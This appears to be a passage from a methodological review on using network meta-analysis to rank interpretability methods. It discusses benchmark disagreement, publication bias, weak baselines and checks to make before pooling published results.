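For images, they ranked 32 models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, which fall into natural, specialised and structured categories. They compared rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The ranking on structured tasks correlated at about 0.7 with the full ranking. Correlations for single tasks averaged about 0.6, and some were negative. The best model also differed across the three categories.

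The Long Range Arena compares eleven models designed for long inputs. Four different models came first across five individual tasks. When Dehghani and colleagues left out one task at a time, the four combinations they list had three different winners. In the reinforcement learning collection they studied, the ranking on a single Atari game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with the overall ranking. The overall ranking also depended on whether they summarised the 46 games by the mean or the median.

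These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. Many of the 55 language models were variants of one another, and two models with almost equal scores can easily swap places, in which case choosing the wrong one matters little. Dehghani and colleagues mostly report changes in order, and we can't infer much from a small change in order about how much performance is at stake, although the negative correlations are harder to dismiss.

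Dehghani and colleagues also say that some benchmarks become standard because reviewers ask for results on them, so authors use them even when others would suit the question better. Most of the tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching two pieces of text, which favours models that can compare the pieces directly. In fields without standard benchmarks, researchers can choose tasks that suit their method, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". Interpretability has some of both problems, since SAE papers share a few popular models and metrics while many other papers design their own tests.

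### What newer work adds

More recently, researchers have studied which datasets are needed to reproduce a full ranking. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, describe each dataset by features such as its size or the shape of its data. One of their most successful strategies, "farthest-first" selection, repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. With 112 time series datasets and 35 classifiers, five datasets chosen by their best strategy were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full benchmark.

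The result did not hold in every field. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets and nine models, selecting datasets carefully was hardly better than choosing them at random. Careful selection helped with 57 language tasks, but one farthest-first strategy that reproduced the overall ranking well did worse than random choice on a measure that rewards placing the right model at the top. A subset of benchmarks can therefore preserve most of a ranking and still put the wrong model first.

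Gusev and Zaytsev treat the full benchmark as the correct answer, so their method cannot be used to check whether that benchmark contains the right tasks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them in the main analysis. They expected benchmarks of the same concept to rank the models similarly, and benchmarks of different concepts to agree less.

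Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Rankings on a common accuracy score for social bias were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. In a regression that included both shared score format and shared concept, format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as concept (0.275 against 0.138). When score formats were distinguished only by whether a language model graded the answers, a shared concept had no positive effect on agreement.

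Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts, so weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. But their results suggest that two benchmarks called "steering" may not belong in the same outcome, and that two benchmarks may agree because both use a language model as judge. A reviewer could check how well benchmarks agree by ranking interpretability methods on each one and comparing the orders, though with only a few shared methods the correlations would be very uncertain.

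### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

The largest test of this kind for interpretability methods is LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It compares 17 methods that make saliency maps. Fourteen are attribution methods, and the other three use attention weights, so they work only on transformers. It uses 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity.

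The tests cover ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, with three datasets and three model architectures for each. Two architectures in each group are convolutional networks, which can't use the attention methods, and three other methods don't work on point clouds. The total is

$$\underbrace{(14+14+17)\times 3\times 20}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{(14+14+17)\times 3\times 20}_{\text{volumes}} + \underbrace{(11+11+14)\times 3\times 20}_{\text{point clouds}} = 7{,}560$$

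combinations of method, model, dataset and metric.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* begins with a table of 18 earlier studies, all on images. Most used between two and nine of the methods and no more than four metrics, and some relied on visual judgement alone. Their conclusions conflicted on several methods, including the popular GradCAM. None of them included Expected Gradients, so a reviewer who collected only those studies could not have ranked it. That method, which averages integrated gradients over many starting points, was among the best in LATEC for both faithfulness and robustness.

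The table shows average ranks for seven of the methods on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). The standard deviation in brackets shows how much a method's rank varies across the metrics for that criterion.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.0) | 7.0 (0.8) |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 (3.4) | 4.2 (3.3) | 17.0 (0.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 (3.8) | 8.3 (5.2) | 3.0 (0.0) |
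| LRP attention | 7.5 (6.0) | 8.2 (4.4) | 12.3 (1.2) |
| GradCAM | 8.0 (3.3) | 6.5 (3.3) | 12.0 (0.8) |
| LRP | 12.5 (4.0) | 11.2 (4.1) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 (2.7) | 14.5 (4.3) | 14.3 (1.7) |

No method does well on everything. Expected Gradients ranks last on all three complexity metrics, while LRP ranks first on all three but does badly on the other criteria. The average can also hide strong disagreement between metrics. LRP attention ranks first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so a paper that used only one of these metrics could present it as the best method or as one of the worst.

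*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* uses Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether a method's ranks on different metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, they did in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. The figure varied greatly by method, from about 27% for four methods, including plain DeepLIFT, to 89% for Kernel SHAP, which the metrics mostly rank as poor. For complexity, the figure was 100%.

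Metrics, like studies, can agree because they share a flaw, so the perfect agreement among the three complexity metrics is not reassuring. All three treat each pixel separately, so a map with a few scattered pixels scores better than one with a single compact region, even though a person would probably find the compact one simpler.

The proposed remedy is to rank the methods on each of many metrics before combining the results. For each metric, the analyst standardises the scores, takes the median score for each pair of dataset and model, averages these medians and ranks the methods. The analyst then reports the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within each criterion. Using ranks prevents a metric with extreme values from dominating, and a high standard deviation shows that the metrics disagree about a method, which the mean alone would hide.

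Averaging ranks is better than averaging raw scores, but it still ignores the size of differences between methods, and the result depends on which methods are included. It also gives extra weight to ideas that several metrics share, such as removing pixels in order of importance.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures for the same kind of data, but not between different kinds of data. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, had an average faithfulness rank of 14.7 out of 17 on images and 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, where it was the best method.

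### Meta-Rank and later studies

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues reported a less encouraging result about datasets and architectures. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, which combined 13 pairs of image dataset and convolutional network with two versions of the deletion test, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important.

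They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. Rankings were strongly correlated in two of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset, and in five of 18 comparisons between datasets with the same network. Rankings from the two versions of the deletion test were not strongly correlated in any of nine comparisons. Rankings stayed almost the same between checkpoints from a single training run, however, so testing several checkpoints gives little evidence about whether a result holds for other models.

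Duan and colleagues then combined the 26 rankings into a score called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they calculated the share of cases in which $p$ beat $q$, and converted it to log odds. The scores $\kappa$ are meant to satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)}$$

for every pair. Eight methods give 28 such equations, which usually can't all hold exactly, so the scores are a compromise, much like the estimates in an NMA. But Meta-Rank counts a tiny win the same as a large one, and the published scores have no standard errors.

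Input × Gradient ranks first on the leaderboard with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution is last with −3.97. The 0.25 gap between the top two implies that Input × Gradient would beat integrated gradients about 56% of the time. With 26 cases, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 10 percentage points even if the cases are independent, and these cases share datasets and networks. The data therefore don't show which of the top two methods is better, but they clearly place both above deconvolution.

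The two benchmarks agree more than their conclusions suggest. Six methods appear in both, and the three with the best average faithfulness ranks on images in LATEC also lead Meta-Rank, with Input × Gradient first in both. However, a fourth method, guided backpropagation, is only a fraction of a place behind them in LATEC. The conclusions may differ because single test cases can disagree widely while broad averages stay fairly steady. They may also differ because LATEC includes some methods that do badly on nearly every image metric, which makes its rankings look more alike.

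Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) agree with Duan and colleagues. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, they tested metrics on eight image datasets and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. They recommend rerunning the metrics for each intended use.

The same dispute has arisen in medical imaging. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's saliency maps changed during fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after. The scores below measure the overlap between the earlier and later maps, where 1 means no change.

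| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. This disagreement matters less for comparing the methods, because LayerCAM's maps are more stable than Grad-CAM++'s on all three networks. However, LayerCAM's lead is 0.13 on InceptionV3 and 0.14 on ResNet50V2, but only 0.01 on DenseNet201. A ranking would omit this variation, which an NMA would include as an effect that depends on the network.

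### What network meta-analysis can do about it

An NMA can treat the benchmarks as a sample and fit a random-effects model, where tau is the standard deviation of one method's lead over another across benchmarks. If the benchmark lottery is severe, meaning that the ranking depends heavily on which benchmarks are chosen, tau will be large and the prediction interval will include wins for either method. Tau and the prediction interval are more informative than a count of how often the order changed, because they show whether the changes are large enough to matter.

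If a reviewer analyzed faithfulness, robustness and complexity separately, Expected Gradients would rank near the top for two of them and at the bottom for the third. LATEC's published data include all 378,000 scores, so a reviewer could fit a separate model to each metric.

The reviewer can also repeat the analysis with one benchmark left out. Suppose a probe leads SAE latents by 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.03 in AUROC on four benchmarks and trails by 0.08 on a fifth (the numbers are invented). The average lead is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Without the fifth benchmark, the lead is 0.045, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.07. Leaving out any one of the other four instead lowers the lead from 0.02 to between 0.010 and 0.018. The review should tell readers that the conclusion that probes are better depends on excluding the fifth benchmark.

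The calculation can't show whether the fifth benchmark is an error or the most realistic of the five. Perhaps the first four test for easy topics such as sport and medicine, and the fifth tests for deception. The average would then give topics 80% of the weight only because labelled texts on them are easy to find. Somebody building a deception monitor should give the most weight to the fifth result, even though it is the outlier.

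The main problem with treating benchmarks as a sample is that nobody drew them at random from all the tasks people care about. Researchers chose them because data existed, earlier papers had used them, or they suited a method. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that researchers choose and tune their methods to do well on existing benchmarks, so it is hard to say what wider population the scores represent. The reviewer also often has a reason to expect a larger effect on one benchmark than on another, and then the effects are not exchangeable.

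A prediction interval also doesn't cover tasks unlike those in the benchmarks, such as long conversations when every benchmark uses short texts. The reviewer can reduce this problem by describing the intended use before looking at the results and giving more weight to the benchmarks that resemble it. Those weights are a matter of judgement, so the report should include the result for each benchmark so that readers with a different use in mind can apply their own weights.

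## Allowing for unpublished results and weak baselines

A network meta-analysis can use only the results that researchers report, and they don't report everything they find. Suppose a laboratory invents a way to detect concepts and compares it with a linear probe. Its published lead over the probe may be too large for any of four reasons:

- The laboratory would have published nothing if its method had lost.
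- It tested several layers and metrics but reported only those on which its method did best.
- It put little effort into tuning the probe.
- It favoured its own method in some other way, such as choosing tasks that suit it.

The last two often occur together, but they are separate problems. Researchers who didn't invent the method can also run a weak probe if they are rushed. An inventor who tunes the probe well can still choose tasks that favor the new method.

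### How bias travels through a network

Write $d_X$ for the true lead of method X over the probe and $b_X$ for the bias in its published lead. With the same notation for method Y, the indirect estimate of Y's lead over X is

$$(d_Y + b_Y) - (d_X + b_X) = (d_Y - d_X) + (b_Y - b_X).$$

The biases cancel only if they are equal. In this invented example, a well-tuned probe has an AUROC of 0.90, method X also scores 0.90, and method Y scores 0.92. Each method's inventors run their own probe.

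| | Probe in X's study | Probe in Y's study | X's lead over probe | Y's lead over probe | Indirect lead of Y over X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes well tuned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both equally under-tuned | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Only X's probe under-tuned | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

If both probes are equally weak, the comparison of X with Y is still correct, but X appears to beat the probe even if a strong probe would do just as well. If only X's inventors use a weak probe, X also appears to beat Y, even if it is no better.

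Selective reporting causes the same problem when one team has more results to choose from. Suppose X's true lead is the same at every layer and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If X's inventors test five layers and report the best, the published lead will be too high by 0.023 on average, or by 0.037 if they test twenty. If Y's inventors tested only one layer, their result has no such bias to cancel X's when the two methods are compared.

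Unpublished failures can distort a comparison even when every laboratory follows the same publication rule. Suppose laboratories publish only if their method beats the probe, and each study has a standard error of 0.02. A method that is only as good as the probe will have an average published lead of 0.016. A method with a true lead of 0.03 rarely loses, so its average published lead is only slightly too high at 0.033. The apparent difference between the two methods is then 0.017, little more than half the true difference of 0.03.

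Bias in favour of new methods is worse when inventors compare each method with its predecessor instead of a shared baseline, because the biases add up along the chain of comparisons. If method B's inventors overstate its lead over method A by 0.02, and method C's inventors overstate its lead over B by 0.02, the indirect estimate of C's lead over A is too high by 0.04.

In medicine, we can see both the published and the unpublished results of some antidepressant trials. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* (Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud, 2012) used 74 trials of twelve drugs, all registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 51 of the trials had published results. The effects are in standard deviations of a depression score. When only the published trials were used, venlafaxine and duloxetine each looked better by about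 0.1, so the difference between them hardly changed. But mirtazapine's effect rose from 0.35 to 0.57 while fluoxetine's rose only from 0.26 to 0.29, so the gap between these two drugs tripled, from 0.09 to 0.28. Four of mirtazapine's ten trials were unpublished, and none of fluoxetine's five.

Using the published data changed the estimate by at least 100% for 30 of the 66 pairs of drugs, and reversed the order of 13. Those percentages are large partly because the drugs are so similar that even a small shift is large relative to the difference between them. But the rankings also changed a lot. When Trinquart and colleagues used published data for mirtazapine alone and FDA data for the rest, mirtazapine's probability of being the best drug rose from 7% to 81%.

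They also tried to separate the effect of missing trials from that of selective analysis within the published trials. Each on its own changed about 20 of the 66 estimates by at least 100%. A reviewer who found every unpublished trial but relied on the journals' figures for the published ones would therefore still have had some seriously distorted estimates.

### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

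The best evidence on weak baselines in machine learning comes from fluid dynamics, a field far from interpretability. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles on using neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods can. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning was better and four that it was worse.

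McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each of the 76 articles had compared speeds at equal accuracy (or accuracies at equal speed), and whether it had used an efficient standard method as the baseline. A standard solver can run much faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so timing a highly accurate solver against a rough neural network is unfair. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) failed at least one check. McGreivy and Hakim passed articles when they were unsure, so the true share may be higher.

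They also reran the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines, and the baseline did better in seven. One neural network that had been a thousand times faster than its original baseline was seven times faster than the stronger one, and another network was ten times slower than its stronger baseline. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

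To look for selective reporting, they compared the 76 articles with 60 others about a type of neural network that researchers know to be slower than standard methods. Relative speed or amount of computation appeared in 80% of the abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second. Only the first group had to report such a comparison to be included, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. But only 12% of the second group reported relative speed anywhere in the article, which is hard to explain if authors report good and bad results alike.

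The incentives are much the same in interpretability, where a new method is easier to publish if it wins, but the causes of weak baselines are partly different. McGreivy and Hakim blame a lack of expertise, since choosing a good solver is difficult even for specialists. Logistic regression and prompting are familiar to any interpretability researcher, so an author has less excuse for running them badly, and a reader can more easily notice. The errors are also smaller, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, whereas a speed-up can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the leads in interpretability are often only a few hundredths, so a small bias is enough to reverse them. A reviewer should expect weak baselines to be common in interpretability papers, but shouldn't assume that 79% of the papers have them.

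### Small samples and registered reports

A classifier should become more accurate with more data, or at least no less accurate. In published studies that diagnose brain disorders with machine learning, accuracy falls as the sample grows. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, attribute this to overfitting and publication bias, both of which matter most in small studies. They model the accuracy that a team obtains from $n$ patients as

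$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy with unlimited data and $\alpha n^{\beta}$ is a penalty that shrinks as $n$ grows. The random error $w_n$ is above zero on average, because of overfitting, and both its average and its spread shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The team publishes only if $y_n$ exceeds some threshold. Fitting this model to published accuracies gives an estimate of $A$ with the bias removed.

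Saidi and colleagues compared three of these estimates with later, larger studies. For Alzheimer's disease, the model gave 0.88 and a study of 85,721 people found 0.91. For schizophrenia, the figures were 0.73 and 0.80. Both later results fell within the model's 95% intervals. For autism, the model gave 0.87, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.93, but the larger study found only 0.75, so the corrected estimate was still too optimistic in one of the three cases.

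In interpretability, the small samples are usually of models, concepts and datasets, not texts. A paper that demonstrates a method on one model and three concepts is like a diagnostic study with few patients, and it is easy to find three concepts on which the method happens to do well.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the experiment and promises to publish whatever the result, so the result can't affect publication. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so some of the gap may not be due to bias. The 44% also doesn't measure how often a new interpretability method beats a good baseline. But a gap this large suggests that a high success rate in ordinary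 papers is a poor guide to how often the experiments succeeded.

### Evidence from interpretability

Searches in early December 2026 found no count of how many interpretability papers report positive results, so there is no known figure to compare with the 93% for fluid equations.

Several audits cover related questions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) checked whether ten papers disclosed their assumptions, not whether their methods outperformed the alternatives. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the research tasks it evaluated, but largely because of errors in running the code. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picked tasks and examples among the field's known pitfalls but doesn't estimate how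 common they are.

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not. The three positive studies each examined a single example, and their baselines varied in rigour. Most other papers had judged SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error. The early SAE literature therefore had few fair comparisons of any kind, which is a different problem from having many doubtful positive results.

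Kantamneni and colleagues then found that SAEs gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on their 113 datasets. Their blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how close they came to reporting a more favourable result. Combining SAE latents from all the words in a text raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last word. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%. They say this happened repeatedly and was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win". A team that stopped at 19.6% would have published a misleading result without being dishonest.

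In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released another negative result. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested the probes on new kinds of request and new ways of disguising them. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, and retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team published this as an online post because they did not consider it a good fit for a paper. The two negative results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

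*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites "a growing number of negative results" on practical tasks and reports another from artificial data. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

These papers show that interpretability researchers do publish failures, at least of a famous method. We can't tell from them how many failures remain unpublished, and the change from positive to negative results has other possible explanations. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks where the concept is known in advance, while the positive ones concern the discovery of unknown concepts. If so, the task is an effect modifier, and both sets of results could be right.

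A negative result can also be unfair to the method. Readers of the blog post objected that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task. A concept might be spread over many latents at that layer but captured by a few at another, which would hurt the SAE probes more than the ordinary ones. One reader agreed that using a single layer favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

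*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, so it shows how much an author could gain from selective reporting. SAEs beat a dense baseline by an average of 0.16 on three tasks involving pairs of proof-checking languages, but trailed it by an average of 0.01 on seven tasks involving programming languages. On the Java task, the result depended on the baseline, with SAEs 0.007 ahead of the dense one and 0.015 behind another, labelled "strings". An author who reported only one task and one baseline could have concluded either that SAEs beat the baseline or that they trailed it.

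An NMA can be biased against the methods that have had the most scrutiny. Outsiders have tested SAEs against strong baselines, but often only the inventors have tested a newer, less well-known method. If inventors overstate their leads by 0.03 and outsiders don't, an indirect comparison will make SAEs look 0.03 worse than they are relative to the new method.

### Funnel plots

The usual check for missing studies is a funnel plot, which places each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical one. Results from small studies vary more, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel around the average. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap.

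Each comparison in a network has its own average effect, so *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* proposes a comparison-adjusted funnel plot, which shows how far each study's effect lies from the average for its comparison. The reviewer must first order the methods meaningfully, for instance from oldest to newest, so that a positive difference always favours the newer method. Otherwise, biases in favour of new methods would appear on both sides of the plot, which could then look symmetrical.

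This plot is useless for the concept-detection network because 81 of the 82 links have only one study. That study's effect is also the link's average, so its point lies exactly at zero however biased it is. *Impact of Physical Activity on Cognitive Decline, Dementia, and Its Subtypes* cites a rule of thumb that funnel plots should be used only with at least ten studies.

Even with more studies, a symmetrical plot can't rule out publication bias. Trinquart and colleagues saw no asymmetry in any of their twelve antidepressant comparisons, although nearly a third of the trials were missing. In *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias*, Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur (2022) explain that methods based on asymmetry assume that small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects, and that the largest studies are published whatever they find. These methods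 also perform poorly when the true effects vary, as they surely do between language models.

Different checks for unpublished results can give different answers on the same data. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, tested whether effect size was related to standard error. Smaller experiments reported a larger advantage for person and AI together over the person alone (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing from a funnel plot, added none. The results showed no significant asymmetry for the harder comparison, which is whether the combination also beats the AI alone.

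An earlier version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a similar pattern and suggested that researchers and journals care mostly about the comparison with the person alone. By the same reasoning, an interpretability paper's comparison between its own method and a baseline is more suspect than its comparison between two baselines. A reviewer could analyze only the comparisons in which the authors had no stake, though this may leave the newest methods out of the network.

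### Regression and selection models

Regression models go further and try to correct the estimates. For a comparison of two methods in study $i$, a simple version is

$$y_i = \theta_i + I_i\,\beta\,SE_i + e_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the corrected effect and $e_i$ is sampling error. The reviewer sets $I_i$ to 1 if bias probably favours the first method, −1 if it favours the second, and 0 if there is no reason to expect either. The slope $\beta$ measures how fast the bias grows with the standard error, and the correction amounts to predicting the result of an infinitely large study.

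A selection model instead estimates each study's chance of publication and gives more weight to the kinds of study that are seldom published. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) applied both approaches to the published antidepressant trials and compared the results with the FDA data. The table shows the effects of four of the twelve drugs relative to placebo.

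| Drug | Published trials, uncorrected | Regression model | Selection model | FDA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Paroxetine | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Sertraline | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The selection model corrected the estimate for paroxetine almost exactly but left much of the bias in the estimate for sertraline. The regression model removed nearly all of fluoxetine's estimated effect, although every fluoxetine trial had been published and the uncorrected estimate was about right. The regression model's estimates were also very uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.35.

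Both models assume that bias works in a similar way across the network. This was plausible for the antidepressants, since every trial was an industry-sponsored comparison with placebo, but it is much less plausible for interpretability, where outsiders have tested some methods and only the inventors have tested others. The selection model also needed initial guesses about how likely trials were to be published, such as a typical chance of 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least precise. Nobody has the data to make such guesses for interpretability papers.

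All these tools also need a standard error for each study. If a paper doesn't report one, a rough estimate from the number of texts is a poor substitute, because the tools would then test whether bias depends on the number of texts. A team can easily add texts without strengthening its baseline.

### A covariate for inventors

A reviewer can also record who invented each method and use the model to estimate how much inventors overstate their results. Medical reviews have looked for sponsor bias in a similar way. *Comparative efficacy and safety of second-line treatments*, a network meta-analysis of lung cancer drugs, counted a drug as sponsored if the company that developed and marketed it had paid for the trial.

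Ades and colleagues describe the general model, in which a study at low risk of bias estimates the true effect $\delta_i$, while one at high risk estimates $\delta_i + \beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ varies around an average bias $b$. The data in an NMA may be enough to estimate $b$, and researchers have used this approach for sponsor bias and bias towards new drugs.

The model works only if some methods have results from both their inventors and outsiders. Suppose each of ten new probes has one comparison with logistic regression, run by its inventors. The network then has ten results but eleven unknowns: the ten true leads and the average bias. A measured lead of 0.04 could be a true lead of 0.04 with no bias, or a true lead of 0.01 with a bias of 0.03, and there is no way to tell which from these results.

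The covariate can be hard to code. A researcher may favour a method without having invented it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with SAEs. A paper's main purpose is sometimes a useful clue. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps and found that in 51.9% of them the user study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation. Researchers evaluating their own innovation this way probably had more at stake than those whose main contribution was the user study.

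When the bias can't be estimated, the reviewer can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If X leads Y by 0.02 when both are compared through a shared baseline, the lead disappears if X's inventors overstated their result by 0.02 more than Y's inventors did. A reader can then judge whether a bias that large is likely. Comparing the baseline's scores across studies also helps. If logistic regression scores 0.90 in one paper and 0.86 in another, on the same model and dataset, the reviewer should find out why before pooling the two papers' results.

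### Preventing the problem

These corrections need data that interpretability lacks, so prevention matters more. Researchers can preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, metrics, layers and baselines before running the experiment, which makes it harder to report only the best of twenty layers. Registered reports also deal with unpublished failures, and McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to accept them.

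Preregistration has been tried in machine learning, including at a NeurIPS workshop, but it hasn't caught on. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) attributes this partly to the speed of the field and researchers' need for flexibility. This objection is partly valid in interpretability, where much of the work is exploratory and nobody can specify in advance how to find a concept they don't yet know about. It is weaker for a paper that claims one method beats another, because researchers can explore first, then preregister the comparison and run it on new data.

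Karl and colleagues mention three existing outlets for null results: two workshops, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, and a journal that has been fairly inactive in recent years. They think a paper showing that an existing method does worse than expected is easier to publish than one showing that a new method fails to beat existing ones. The negative results on SAEs are of the first kind. A laboratory has much less to gain from writing up the failure of its own new method.

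Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for results that don't fit into papers, including failures, replications and partial results. Researchers already discuss these on forums and chat servers, but these discussions are scattered and may be deleted. If researchers used the platform, reviewers could find such results more easily.

The main objection to publishing more failures is that many are uninformative. An SAE can fail because SAEs are unsuitable for the task or because somebody trained it badly, and a short report may not include enough detail to tell which. Lee (2026) warns that many low-effort reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, and proposes labelling each failure as a flaw in the study's method, a sound null result, or unclear. Lee also concedes that researchers have little reason to do this extra work unless it counts towards hiring and promotion.

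Preregistration and new outlets don't guarantee strong baselines, because a team can preregister a weak one and publish the result anywhere. Registered reports help more because referees see the plan before the experiment, when they can still ask for a better-tuned probe and the team doesn't yet know whether that probe would outperform its method.

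## Choosing between pooling, linking models and new common experiments

Someone who wants to know which of two methods is better can pool published comparisons in an NMA, link published scores through a statistical model, or run both methods again in one experiment. Interpretability researchers can often run the new experiment because many models, datasets and methods are public, whereas medical reviewers rarely can, because a new trial takes years and needs patients. An NMA of interpretability methods therefore has to make the new experiment unnecessary, or at least show which experiment is most needed.

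### Five checks before pooling

The steps described so far give a reviewer five checks to make in order:

1. Is the network connected? If no path of comparisons joins two methods, a standard NMA can't compare them, and somebody has to run a study that does.
2. Are the effect modifiers balanced? If studies of different comparisons used different kinds of model, data or tuning, the reviewer should narrow the question until the remaining studies match.
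3. Are the errors known? If papers report no spread, the reviewer needs their raw results or a cautious guess.
4. Do the loops agree? If direct and indirect estimates conflict, the reviewer has to find out why before pooling. If no loop crosses studies, the indirect estimates remain untested.
5. Would plausible bias change the choice? If it would, a new experiment on the decisive comparison is worth more than further analysis.

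*A process for assessing the feasibility of a network meta-analysis*, a case study of breast cancer treatments, describes how medical reviewers already make the first two checks before fitting a model. Low heterogeneity doesn't prove that effect modifiers are balanced. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* gives a hypothetical example with three arthritis drugs, each tested only against placebo. Trials of the same drug agree perfectly, but trials of different drugs enrolled patients with different disease severity, so every indirect comparison between the drugs is biased.

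The concept-detection network passes the first check because a path connects any two of its 17 methods. It fails the second because the studies in its only cross-study loop used different models. With only one such loop, the fourth check can't show whether the difference in models matters. On present evidence, a reviewer could publish a map of this network but not a ranking of its methods.

### Rating confidence with CINeMA

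Even a network that passes the first four checks produces some estimates that deserve more trust than others. CINeMA (Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis) is a free web tool for rating confidence in each estimate. Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues (2020), in *CINeMA*, note that fewer than 1% of published NMAs assess the credibility of their conclusions. Their tool covers bias within studies, reporting bias, indirectness (whether the studies fit the question), imprecision, heterogeneity, and incoherence (their word for inconsistency). For most of these, an estimate gets "no concerns", "some concerns" or "major concerns".

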